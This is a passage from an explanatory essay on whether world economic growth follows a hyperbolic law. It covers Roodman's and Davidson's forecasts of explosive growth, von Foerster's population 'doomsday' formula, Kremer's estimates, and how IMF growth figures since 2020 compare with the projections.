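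If such a bottleneck held growth to 10% a year, an economy that started at 2% could follow the hyperbolic law for 73 years and still never reach the threshold for explosive growth. Evidence that the law holds at ordinary growth rates cannot rule out this outcome.

### Why the range of dates is lopsided

If the starting growth rate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the date of explosive growth can move later by more than it can move earlier. Suppose the best guess is 3%, but the true rate might be 1.5 times as high (4.5%) or lower by the same factor (2%). Explosive growth is 55 years away at 3%, 34 years away at 4.5% and 85 years away at 2%. The higher rate brings the date forward by about 20 years, and the lower one pushes it back by 30.

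The time T depends on 1/g₀, so it grows without limit as the starting rate falls towards zero, but can shrink only towards zero as the rate rises. The effect is even more lopsided when the error is the same number of percentage points in either direction. A starting rate of 3% gives 55 years, while a rate two points lower gives 176 years and a rate two points higher gives 30.

The asymmetry between early and late dates grows at more extreme odds. Suppose uncertainty about the starting rate follows a bell curve on the log scale, centred on 3%, with a one in ten chance that the rate is below 2% and a one in ten chance that it is above 4.5%. The median time to 30% growth is then 55 years. There is a one in a hundred chance that it takes less than 23 years, which is 32 years below the median, and a one in a hundred chance that it takes more than about 120, which is about 65 years above it.

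Someone who gives equal weight to starting growth rates of 2% and 7% expects explosive growth in either about 85 years or about 20. Averaging the rates before using the formula hides this split, because the midpoint, 4.5%, gives 34 years. Averaging the two times hides it too, giving 52 years.

Published forecasts show the same skew, though the starting rate is only one of its causes. Davidson reports that Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The range extends nine years before the median and 22 years after it. Random shocks can act much like a lower starting rate, since an early setback leaves the economy smaller and growing more slowly from then on. Roodman also gives a symmetrical margin of 16 years either side of his explosion date of 2047, but that margin measures how precisely the data determine the median date.

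Davidson built a second model as a check on the first, and its distribution of projected dates has a much longer tail. The model divides the history of world output into periods over which output grew by the same factor, and records how the growth rate changed from each period to the next. To project forward, it starts from recent growth of about 3.5% and draws at random from these past changes, with more weight on recent ones. It gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 and 50% by 2093, but only 70% by 2200.

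In the remaining runs, growth takes even longer to reach 30%, and in 15% of all runs it never does. Davidson doesn't take the exact figures seriously, but he found that a substantial chance of no explosive growth within a century remained when he varied the model's inputs widely. In the runs that never reach 30%, the growth rate tends to fall over the long term. The formula for T can't represent these runs because it assumes that growth can only accelerate.

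## The hyperbolic models fitted to population and world output

The first well-known projection from the hyperbolic law concerned people rather than output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and published it in the journal *Science*. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, gives their formula as

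P = 179 billion / (2026.9 − t)^0.99

where P is world population and t is the calendar year. The expression in brackets is the number of years left, so population becomes infinite late in 2026. The title of the article named the day: "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The day was a joke, since it is a Friday the thirteenth and also von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out. The year came from the fit.

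Under the hyperbolic law, size is proportional to the years left raised to the power −1/B. An exponent of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate of population rose almost exactly in proportion to population. Taagepera credits André de Cailleux with noticing the pattern by 1951. Researchers who rediscovered or confirmed it between 1958 and 1979 put the end date between 2005 and 2027.

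### Where population left the curve

The formula gives a population of more than a trillion in early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday. It gives 53 billion for the middle of 2023, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses for that year is 8.06 billion. Under the formula, the growth rate should be heading for infinity, but it had fallen to about 1% a year by 2019, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

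The table sets the formula beside the population estimates that Roodman compiled.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.1 | 7.6 |

World population stayed above the doomsday curve for more than thirty years after the formula's publication, until 1993 or 1994. In 1968, actual growth peaked at 2.1% a year, while the formula implied 1.7%. The actual rate then fell as the implied rate kept rising, and the two crossed in about 1974. Population was by then more than 13% above the curve, so it took another twenty years of slower growth for the curve to catch up. Someone who compared the forecast with population totals would therefore have noticed the break about two decades later than someone who compared growth rates.

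Taagepera dates the break even earlier. He fitted the same kind of formula to data from 400 to 1900 only, and got an end date of 1980 and an exponent equivalent to a B of 1.43. Actual population was 2% below this curve in 1920, 11% below in 1940 and 28% below in 1960. If he is right, the slowdown began before von Foerster and his colleagues published, and their end date was as late as 2026 partly because their data already included some of the slowdown. The two world wars account for some of the shortfall by 1950, as Taagepera notes, so the early shortfall is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the gap that opened later.

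### A plot on which a hyperbola is a straight line

Roodman thinks that von Foerster's team probably settled on an end date first, somewhat informally, and then fitted the rest of the formula as a straight line through logarithms. This works because taking logarithms of both sides gives

log P = log(179 billion) − 0.99 × log(2026.9 − t)

If both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one measures years left before the end date, a hyperbola is a straight line with slope −1/B, while exponential growth is a curve. Also in 1960, the ecologist Edward Deevey published a log-log plot of human population covering a million years. It too was roughly straight, which implied infinite population at around the present.

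Roodman plots GWP in this way against years before 2050. On that logarithmic axis, 10,000 BCE is at about 12,000, 1050 CE at 1,000, 1950 at 100 and 2040 at 10, so roughly equal steps cover 11,000 years, then 900, then 90. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as slight waves in it.

The plot makes the law look more accurate than it is. GWP rose about 46,000-fold over the period, so the vertical axis covers almost five powers of ten. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misses the line by only about a fifteenth of the plot's height.

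Whoever draws the plot must also choose its end date in advance, which determines how much of its width the recent decades fill. The years from 1950 to 2019 fill a fifth of the width with an end date of 2050, but would fill less than a tenth with 2150, which would also compress any slowdown in those years.

For the same reason, the plot is a poor way to find the end date. Moving the end date from 2050 to 2150 puts 10,000 BCE less than 1% further from it, but puts 2019 four times as far away (131 years instead of 31). Only the last few points can be used to distinguish one end date from another, and a small change in the slope can make up for most of the difference. Yakovenko illustrates this with the population fits of Johansen and Sornette, who tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. These correspond to B values of 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88, so B falls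 as the end date gets later.

### The singularity that became a peak

Yakovenko, a physicist, plots the inverse of population, 1/P, against calendar time. If B is exactly 1, the inverse falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the end date. This method assumes the value of B but doesn't require choosing the end date beforehand. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, four years after von Foerster's date.

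His fit applies only from about 1700. For the earlier millennia he needs a different curve. It begins as exponential growth, with population taking about three thousand years to triple, and gradually becomes hyperbolic. That curve reaches its singularity in 3130, so the faster growth from around 1700 moved the projected date eleven centuries closer. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and he rejects the assumption, common since 1960, that one hyperbola covers all of human history.

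After 2000 the points rise above the straight line, because population is growing more slowly than the hyperbola requires. To follow them, Yakovenko replaces the number of years left, 2030 − t, with

√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

which is almost the same as 2030 − t when the date is far off but can never fall below 32. The singularity turns into a maximum. In his full fit, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

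The formula mostly determines the timing of this peak. It is symmetrical about 2030, so population must peak then regardless of birth and death rates. The curve also fits the level of population much better than its growth rate. It implies that growth peaked at about 1.6% a year in the late 1990s, but the actual peak was 2.1%, about thirty years earlier.

Formulas that give nearly the same past population can project different futures. Taagepera also modified the hyperbola to follow the slowdown, and his version comes within 3% of the population estimates for the four decades before 2010. It projects that population will level off at 10.2 billion, with no peak. The demographic projections he averaged for comparison put population at 9.2 billion in 2050 and still rising.

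### Fitting growth rates instead of dates

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper approached the problem from the other side. Von Foerster's team had fitted the solution of the hyperbolic law, which gives population as a function of the date. Kremer fitted the law itself. For each interval in a population series going back a million years, he related the growth rate over the interval to the population at its start:

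growth rate = s × (population)^B + constant + random error

This regression tests whether growth was faster when there were more people, and estimates by how much, without needing an end date. To work with population alone, Kremer usually assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence, so any gain in output went into supporting more people.

Roodman reports two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. The higher estimate has a standard error of 0.11 and comes from data that end in 1960, just before fertility began to fall worldwide. Starting from the 1950s population growth rate of 1.9% a year, a B of 1.22 would imply infinite population around 2000.

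Roodman objects that Kremer's regression attaches the same kind of random error to every interval, though the intervals range from a few years to hundreds of thousands. Under the hyperbolic law, a shock also changes growth in later periods. If the regression is correct for five-year steps, it can't also be correct for ten-year steps, because two linked five-year steps produce a different spread of outcomes from the one the regression assumes over ten years.

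To see how much this matters, Roodman simulated histories in which B was 0.55 and then tried to recover that value from them. Estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's own method. Kremer's method also overestimated B by 0.02 on average. Roodman acknowledges that the comparison favours his method, because he generated the histories from his own equation. The test shows that Kremer's method is imprecise, but a bias of 0.02 can't explain why Kremer's values of B are about twice as high as those that follow.

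### Roodman's equation

The model that most recent discussion relies on dates from June 2020. Its equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

where dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term sY^(1+B) is the hyperbolic law, and δY is depreciation, with δ slightly below zero. The last term adds chance. W is a random walk, dW is its next step, and σ sets how large the steps are.

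Roodman compares the random part to an apple falling towards a planet whose gravity fluctuates. No one can predict the apple's exact path, but one can calculate the distribution of landing times. Each run of the equation is an alternative history. Of twenty runs that he started from the output of 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE.

Roodman chose the form of the random term for convenience, because it lets a change of variable turn the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that later came into use in finance. The solution gives the exact probability distribution of GWP at any later date, given GWP now, whether the gap is nine years or five thousand. Roodman could therefore compute how probable each observation in his series was given the one before, and choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole sequence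 most probable.

The drawback of this convenience is that the same B governs both growth and the size of the shocks. On the fitted values, the random part of annual growth has a standard deviation of about 0.5% for an economy the size of the world's in 10,000 BCE, and about 10% for one the size of the world's in 2019. Actual GWP has been far steadier. In Roodman's table, annual growth stayed between −1% and 7.5% from 1950 to 2019. He concedes that the restriction may misstate how random economic history has been. Because the equation allows for such large shocks, it also implies that a decade of slow growth could easily happen by chance.

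### The data and the estimates

The preferred series has 36 dates, two thirds of them before 1750. The first two dates are five thousand years apart, and the last two are nine years apart. To estimate output, Roodman multiplies population by income per person. He takes income per person from Maddison where available and otherwise assumes that it rose and fell with population. He gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones, because historians are much less sure of them.

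Roodman keeps only one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019, even though annual figures exist. Annual output tends to fall below its trend in a recession and then return to it, so a high level is often followed by slow growth and a low level by fast growth, the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern. Because annual data exist only for the richest decades, he suspects that including them would pull the estimate of B down.

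These choices produce the preferred B of 0.55 and a median explosion date of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Roodman also tested whether growth is merely exponential, with shocks, and decisively rejected that model. If the fitted equation is true and stays true, the chance that output never explodes, starting from the GWP of 2019, is about 1 in 10^69. Because of that assumption, the figure doesn't measure the real-world chance of an explosion.

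The table shows all four combinations of starting date and recent data that he tried, with standard errors in brackets.

| Series begins | Data after 1950 | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) |

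Adding 990,000 years of prehistory moves the projected date by 6 or 13 years, while switching from one observation per decade to annual data for the last seventy years moves it by 19 or 26. Roodman mildly prefers the last row because, in his view, it avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than people did, and reduces the distortion from short-term cycles.

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date if they all run in the same direction. Roodman divided the earliest values by 2.7 and later ones by progressively smaller factors, down to a 1% adjustment in modern times. B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. When he multiplied by the same factors instead, B rose to 0.62 and the date moved to 2043. This test doesn't cover a series in which some centuries are too high and others too low, which would alter the shape of the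 curve as well as its slope.

The same equation gives different dates for other quantities. For world population since 10,000 BCE, B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's lower estimate, and the median explosion date is 2175. Roodman's series runs to 2019, so it includes half a century of falling population growth. For GWP per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028, but the fit is poor. If the simulations for GWP per person start in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history explodes before 6500 BCE.

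### Where the fit fails its own tests

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the simulated histories spread out enormously over twelve thousand years. A stricter test uses the equation and GWP at each date to predict a distribution for GWP at the next date, then finds the percentile where the actual figure falls. If the equation is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one percentile should not help predict the next.

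With decennial data the positions pass the test for even spread, though Roodman warns that 35 steps may be too few to reveal a failure. The positions fail the test for independence, because a correlation as strong as the one he found would turn up less than 1% of the time if successive positions were unrelated (p = 0.007). The fits with annual data fail both tests.

The correlation comes from two long runs of observations. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 lie progressively higher in their predicted distributions, and those from 1960 onwards lie progressively lower. Both runs persist when Roodman fits the model only to the data before each observation. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model places the actual GWP of 1820 at the 95th percentile. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 are all low.

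The growth rates below explain the two runs. The middle column is sY^B, calculated from Roodman's estimates and GWP at the start of each period. The last column is the average growth that followed. Both are continuous rates.

| Period | Growth implied by output at the start | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1940–1950 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
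| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The world economy grew faster than the fitted curve implies in every period until 1980 except the 1940s, and has grown more slowly than it implies since. The implied growth rate more than tripled between 1950 and 2010, while the actual rate was lower at the end of that period than at the start. Population departed from von Foerster's curve in the same order. It first ran ahead of the curve, then its growth rate dropped below the implied rate, and only much later did its level fall short. This one precedent doesn't prove that output will do the same, but it does mean that a good fit to the level of GWP is weak evidence that the law still holds.

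Long runs of this kind might also suggest that history consists of distinct phases. Roodman recounts that the economist Robin Hanson modelled it that way in 2000, as a sum of exponential growth processes that each dominated for a time. Hanson suggested that output in the next phase would double in a matter of days.

The correlation also makes the standard error of eight years less reliable. It is calculated as if each observation were a fresh draw given the last, so that 35 steps supply 35 independent pieces of evidence. If the steps come in long runs, they supply fewer, and the date is less certain than the standard error suggests. The standard error also doesn't account for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

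The equation assumes independence by making the distribution of future GWP depend only on present GWP. Two economies with an output of $74 trillion get the same forecast even if one has been growing at 1% a year for decades and the other at 10%. Likewise, the 7% growth that the fit implies for 2020 would be the same if output had not grown at all in the previous decade. Recent growth affects the forecast only through the level of output it has produced and, slightly, through the estimates of s and B. The failed test shows that past growth does help predict later growth, because a period of growth below the implied rate has tended to precede another.

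## Starting from the size of the economy or from its observed growth rate

In Roodman's median projection, the world economy grows at about 7% in 2020, because his fitted equation gives that rate for an economy of its size. That is about twice the measured average for the previous two decades. Davidson argues that this mismatch brings the projected date of explosive growth forward by several decades.

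Davidson begins with two growth rates. The model's median for 2020 is 7.1%, even though its data run to 2019 and include decades of slower growth. Income per person in frontier economies, those with the highest incomes and most advanced technology, has grown about 2% a year since 1900.

Growth has to double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7% a year, and another 1.8 times to reach about 24%, which is not far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. A projection that starts at 7% therefore skips the slower half of the doublings. With B at 0.55, the first half takes 65 years and the second only 18, so reaching 24% takes four and a half times as long from 2% as from 7%.

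This reasoning about doublings holds for any hyperbolic law, so a critic would have to dispute either the 2% figure or the assumption that the starting rate can change while B stays the same.

Davidson attributes the 7.1% to the way randomness enters the model. Growth between 2000 and 2019 was below the model's median. Future growth in the model doesn't depend on past growth, so the shortfall counts as bad luck that ended in 2019, and growth returns to the median at once. This rebound alone accounts for the jump to 7.1%. Growth then rises from 7% to 30% because it tends to increase with output. Davidson therefore looked for ways to remove the rebound and keep the acceleration.

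### Two ways to slow the model down

The simpler adjustment multiplies the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every time step, so that growth in 2020 is 2%. In the law g = sY^B, this lowers s and leaves B unchanged. The economy passes through the same sizes but takes three and a half times as long. The 27 years from 2020 to Roodman's explosion date of 2047 become about 95, and growth passes 30% in about 2108, seven years before the explosion. Davidson's simulations, which include random shocks, give a median date of 2110.

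The slowed-down curve no longer fits the past. For an economy the size of the world's in 1820, it implies growth of 0.2% a year, but actual growth over the next fifty years was 0.8%. The adjustment makes sense only if something has since cut growth by about 70% at any given size of economy, while growth still rises with size as strongly as before. Davidson calls his adjustments "hacky" and doesn't claim that they improve the model, but he would give the adjusted versions more weight than the original when forecasting the next few decades.

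Davidson's other adjustment uses the simulation he calls the growth multiplier model, which produced the long-tailed forecast with a median of 2093. In a version based on output doublings, he reduces Roodman's series to 16 dates between 5000 BCE and 2019, each with twice the output of the one before. He calculates the average growth rate between successive dates, then divides each period's rate by the previous period's to get a growth multiplier. The latest multiplier, which compares 2000–2019 with 1977–2000, is 1.19. Over the whole series, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled.

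A projection starts from growth of about 4%, the average for 2000–2019, and draws a multiplier at random from the historical list. If the draw is 1.25, growth in the next period is 5% and output doubles in 14 years. The next draw multiplies that 5%, and so on, so a slow period lowers growth in every later period.

Davidson's preferred version uses periods in which output grows 1.6-fold and gives older evidence less weight. An observation from 1820 counts 53% as much as one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE counts 23% as much. The simulation also adds each multiplier it draws to the list, so a run with several slow periods becomes more likely to have another. Removing this feature barely changes the median, but it reduces the share of runs that never reach explosive growth from about 15% to zero.

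If Davidson starts from actual world growth and weights all periods equally, the median date for explosive growth is 2084, about 40 years later than Roodman's. Giving less weight to old data adds about ten more years. Discounting old data much more steeply would delay the median to 2274, but he considers it unreasonable to base such a long forecast almost entirely on the last fifty years. Starting the simulation at 2% growth instead of the actual rate moves the median to between 2120 and 2140, depending on the length of the periods.

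In the growth multiplier model, Davidson records each change in growth as a ratio because Roodman's equation works that way, so the model is not independent evidence for hyperbolic growth. He notes that recording changes in percentage points would put explosive growth much later, because each doubling of the growth rate would no longer come faster than the last.

The table compares his results with the formula for T, which leaves out random shocks.

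| Growth in 2020 | Date of 30% growth by the formula, B = 0.55 | Median date in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2040 | 2043 (Roodman's model, unadjusted) |
| 3.5% | 2066 | About 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 (scaling by 2/7) or 2120–2140 (growth multiplier) |

The simulated dates are all later than the formula's, partly because of random shocks. An economy that loses 10% and then gains 10% ends up 1% smaller, so shocks lower typical growth even when they average zero. At today's level of output, shocks as large as those in Roodman's fit lower typical growth by about half a percentage point a year. Growth also accelerates more slowly in the growth multiplier model. Its growth rate rises 40% with each doubling of output, which corresponds to a B of 0.49 and moves the formula's date for an economy starting at 2% growth from 2105 to 2116.

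### World growth or frontier growth

The 2% is growth in income per person in the richest countries, while Roodman's model projects total world output, which is growing faster. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to the Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

World growth combines growth in frontier income per person, catch-up by poorer countries and population growth. Catch-up growth slows as a country approaches the frontier, as it did in Japan, and Roodman points out that only frontier growth can raise world income per person permanently. He also notes that population growth, now about 1% a year, falls to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Both are reasons to think 3.5% overstates the growth the world can sustain without an acceleration.

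World growth is nevertheless the more consistent starting point. Roodman estimated B from total output, whose growth includes population growth and catch-up, and the 30% threshold also refers to total output. Putting a per-person growth rate into that equation mixes two quantities.

One could instead use income per person throughout. Roodman uses France to represent the frontier and estimates a B of 0.945 for it, with a standard error of 0.262. With that B, growth in income per person would take about 49 years to rise from 2% to 30%, compared with 85 years when B is 0.55. But the model fits France poorly. Davidson finds that French growth was slower than the model predicts at every data point after 1870.

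The distinction matters less for advanced economies today, because their total output is also growing at about 2%. The Korea Times gives the IMF's figures as 2.0% for 2025 and 2.1% for 2026. But world output is growing faster. For a projection that starts now, a rate of 3% to 3.5% matches the quantity in the equation and puts 30% growth 46 to 55 years away. If world growth first slows to 2% as catch-up and population growth fade, and only then begins to accelerate, the 85 years start from that later date.

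### Which years and which exchange rates

Annual world growth varies too much for a single year to be a good starting rate. DBnomics' *World*, a copy of the IMF's series from before the pandemic, shows average growth of 2.3% in 1991–1993 and 5.3% in 2004–2007. Growth would reach 30% in 72 years from the first rate and in 28 years from the second. Ten-year averages are steadier, at 3.1% for the 1990s, 3.9% for the 2000s and 3.8% for the 2010s, and give 53, 41 and 42 years.

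If growth is accelerating, its average over the last twenty years is close to the growth rate of ten years ago, and treating that average as today's rate puts explosive growth about ten years too late. Dating the average to the middle of its period avoids this error, so average growth of 3.5% over 2000–2020 would imply 30% growth in about 2056 rather than 2066. This correction assumes that growth accelerated during those twenty years, which the data don't clearly show.

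Recent growth figures also change after publication. Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing* notes that the IMF revises its projections at every release, sometimes substantially. ISO 500's *Global economic weakness persisted in 2024* reports that in April 2025 the IMF expected growth of 2.8% for that year. The forecast had risen to 3.2% in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025), and the estimate is now 3.5%. Starting from 2.8%, 3.2% or 3.5% alone would put explosive growth 59, 51 or 46 years away. Estimates of past growth differ too. For 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Growth Tracker* gives 3.0%, while ISO 500 reports an IMF estimate of 3.5%.

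The choice of exchange rates affects each country's weight in the world total. Market exchange rates give poorer countries less weight than purchasing-power rates, which adjust for many goods and services being cheaper there. In 2025, output grew by 4.5% in developing economies and 2.0% in advanced ones, so the world figure of 3.5% implies a weight of about 60% for developing economies. With a weight of 40%, closer to their share at market exchange rates, world growth would have been 3.0%, and the formula would put explosive growth nine years later. Roodman built his series from Maddison's purchasing-power estimates, so the higher growth figure matches his B better.

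### Whether growth has been unusually slow

Davidson accepts that his adjustments could overcorrect if growth has recently been unusually slow. There is some evidence that it has been. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) described projected growth as well below its pre-pandemic averages and discussed the disruption from war in the Middle East. ISO 500, using IMF figures, puts average growth at 3.7% a year for 2000–2019. A recovery from 3.1% to 3.7% would bring explosive growth about ten years closer.

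A return to 7% would be a much larger change, since growth averaged 4.9% in the 1960s, the fastest decade since 1950. The shortfall from the rate implied by Roodman's fit has also widened, from half a percentage point in the 1980s to about one point in the 1990s and 2000s and 2.5 points in the 2010s. If the slowdown were temporary, the shortfall should eventually narrow.

Davidson expects some return to the long-run trend. He considers Roodman's model too aggressive because it assumes the shortfall from that trend disappears at once, and the growth multiplier model too conservative because it assumes the shortfall never fades. He suggests, but does not build, an intermediate model in which part of each shortfall carries over to the next period.

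Suppose growth in 2020 had been 3.5% rather than the implied 7%, and the gap had then closed by a tenth each year while the implied rate kept rising. Growth would have reached roughly 6% by 2026, almost twice the IMF's forecast, so any return to the trend must be much slower than this or must not yet have begun.

### Whether mismeasured output could close the gap

Official statistics may understate growth because price indices handle new products badly. Smartphones had no price before they existed, so statisticians could not record their arrival as a fall in price. If much of modern growth comes from new products, true growth could be faster than the official 3.5%.

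Davidson replies that growth estimates for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same problem. Correcting both would raise past growth as well as recent growth, whereas Roodman's model requires recent growth to rise relative to past growth. He adds, as a loose impression of the economic research, that people do not seem willing to pay enough for free services such as email and social media to make a large difference to GDP growth.

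According to Roodman, De Long's historical series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, following Nordhaus's argument that standard measures miss improvements in quality and variety. Roodman left out this adjustment because quality and variety also improved before 1800, by an amount he could not estimate.

A quadrupling over two hundred years adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. It would raise a starting rate of 3.5% to 4.2% and bring explosive growth nine years closer. With a starting rate of 2%, the same correction would bring it 24 years closer. Mismeasurement could therefore shift the adjusted dates considerably, but it would not justify a starting rate of 7%.

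If true growth had been 7% a year over twenty years in which the statistics showed 3.5%, the statistics would be missing about half of all output by the end. Even then, the model would not match the data, because Roodman's fitted law would imply growth of about 10% rather than 7% if the economy were twice as large as measured.

### The projection compared with growth since 2020

The table compares Roodman's projection with the growth measured since. The projected growth rate for each year follows from an explosion date of 2047 and a B of 0.55. The measured figures for 2020–2022 come from Statista's *Growth of the global gross domestic product (GDP) from 1980 to 2023*, and the rest are the IMF figures already cited.

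| Year | Growth on a path that explodes in 2047 | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8% | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| 2022 | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 8.8% | 3.1% (forecast) |

On the projected path, output in 2026 is 69% higher than in 2019. If the IMF's forecast for 2026 is right, actual output will be only 22% higher. Measured growth came close to the projected rate only in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

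The pandemic explains little of the difference between the hyperbolic path and measured growth. The IMF's pre-pandemic forecasts in DBnomics put growth at 3.4–3.6% a year for 2020–2024, which implies a total increase of 19%. The measured increase was 15%, so the IMF's forecasts were too high by 4 percentage points, while the hyperbolic path, at 43%, was too high by 28.

The shortfall does not formally refute Roodman's model, because with random shocks as large as his fit implies, the chance of a shortfall this large after seven years is about one in seven. But the standard deviation of actual world growth between 1988 and 2019 was only about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 10 in his fit. Shocks as small as those observed could not plausibly explain seven years of growth averaging 2.9% where the path implies 7.8%.

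The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the implied starting rate. If the model were restarted from the actual size of the economy in 2026, with Roodman's original estimates, it would still imply growth of 7% to 8%. Seven years of growth at less than half the projected rate would delay the explosion only from 2047 to about 2051, because growth in the model would again rebound immediately.

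The growth figures are much weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. If growth had started at 2% in 2020 and followed the hyperbolic law with B at 0.55, it would have risen to only about 2.1% by 2026. Normal year-to-year variation would hide that rise. From a start of 3.5%, growth would have reached about 4%. Measured growth has not risen like this since 2022, but a pandemic and a war have disturbed it, and the difference is still too small to rule out that path.

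The adjusted projections will become easier to test as their growth rates rise. If world growth started at 3.5% in 2020, it would reach 5% in the mid-2030s. If it started at 2%, it would not reach 3% until about 2050.

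## Whether faster growth still follows from a larger economy

Every projection so far assumes that an economy grows faster as it gets larger. This is plausible for most of history, because more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. But in rich countries, extra output stopped leading to extra people around 1880. If that broke the feedback loop, the hyperbolic law can predict the date of explosive growth only once something else turns extra output into more ideas.

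### The feedback and its condition

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, because people invest part of what they produce. The models that predict an explosion treat population and technology as accumulable too.

Technology is the important input because ideas are what the economist Paul Romer called non-rival. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, even though each plough can serve only one of them at a time. This is why output more than doubles in Roodman's example of an economy that doubles all its inputs. The growing difficulty of research and fixed inputs such as land both work against this.

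A simple version of these models shows how the forces balance. Let f be the share of output that goes to inputs that don't grow with output, and suppose that each successive 1% improvement in technology takes β per cent more research effort than the last. A 1% improvement first raises output by 1%. The extra output then pays for more of the accumulable inputs, which raise output again, and the total effect is 1/f per cent. If research effort grows in line with output, growth accelerates when

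1/f > β

If land's share, f, is a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 3%. Growth therefore accelerates if the next 1% improvement takes less than 3% more effort, and is exponential if it takes exactly 3% more. If each 1% improvement raises the effort needed for the next by β%, and the accumulable inputs keep pace with output, the scale exponent is B = 1 − βf. Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55 then corresponds to β = 1.35. Delays in building up the inputs would make B smaller.

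Modern estimates of β can be much higher. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value from earlier research on productivity that corresponds to a β of 3. At that value, growth would narrowly fail to accelerate even in an economy with an accumulable population. This doesn't show that the feedback was absent in 1500, because research may have been easier then. But it does mean increasing returns alone don't guarantee hyperbolic growth.

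### What changed around 1880

Since about 1880, birth rates in developed countries have fallen even though incomes have risen. Extra output now makes people richer and better educated instead of increasing their number. Like land, labour is now an input that doesn't grow with output, and it receives about two thirds of GDP.

If we ignore land, f is now two thirds, and a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by only 1.5%. A β of 3 is then far too high for growth to accelerate. Even with a β of 1.35, B is only 0.1, and growth would take 250 years to rise from 2% to 4%, so it would look exponential over a century of measurements.

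Charles Jones developed the standard explanation of the steady growth that followed in his semi-endogenous model of 1995. In this model, research gets harder as technology improves, so research effort must keep growing to sustain a constant rate of progress. In the long run, technology improves at the growth rate of research effort divided by β, which measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 3, technology improves by 2% a year when effort grows by 6% a year, and by a third of a per cent when effort grows by 1%. The model fits the past 80 years, in which the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew no faster than before.

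In 2001, Jones combined the two periods in one model. In it, people have fewer children once they are rich enough, so growth accelerates while they are poor and settles down afterwards. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil had published a similar model a year earlier, in which birth rates fall once technology improves fast enough. Davidson finds these models persuasive but is wary of trusting them too far, because they are complicated and economists designed them to reproduce these long-run patterns.

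The break in 1880 applies only to the richest countries. The growth rate of world output kept rising until the 1960s, partly because poorer countries went through the same change later and partly because some of them were catching up.

Steady growth isn't a safe assumption for the future either. Most models produce exponential growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a tiny change sends growth to infinity or zero. The semi-endogenous model avoids this by deriving exponential growth from exponential population growth, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth, so he takes both stagnation and explosive growth seriously. The economist Pietro Peretto has proposed an alternative model in which growth stays steady because new firms keep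 dividing up research spending. But his model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which is hard to reconcile with how concentrated many markets are.

### A few jumps instead of a steady acceleration

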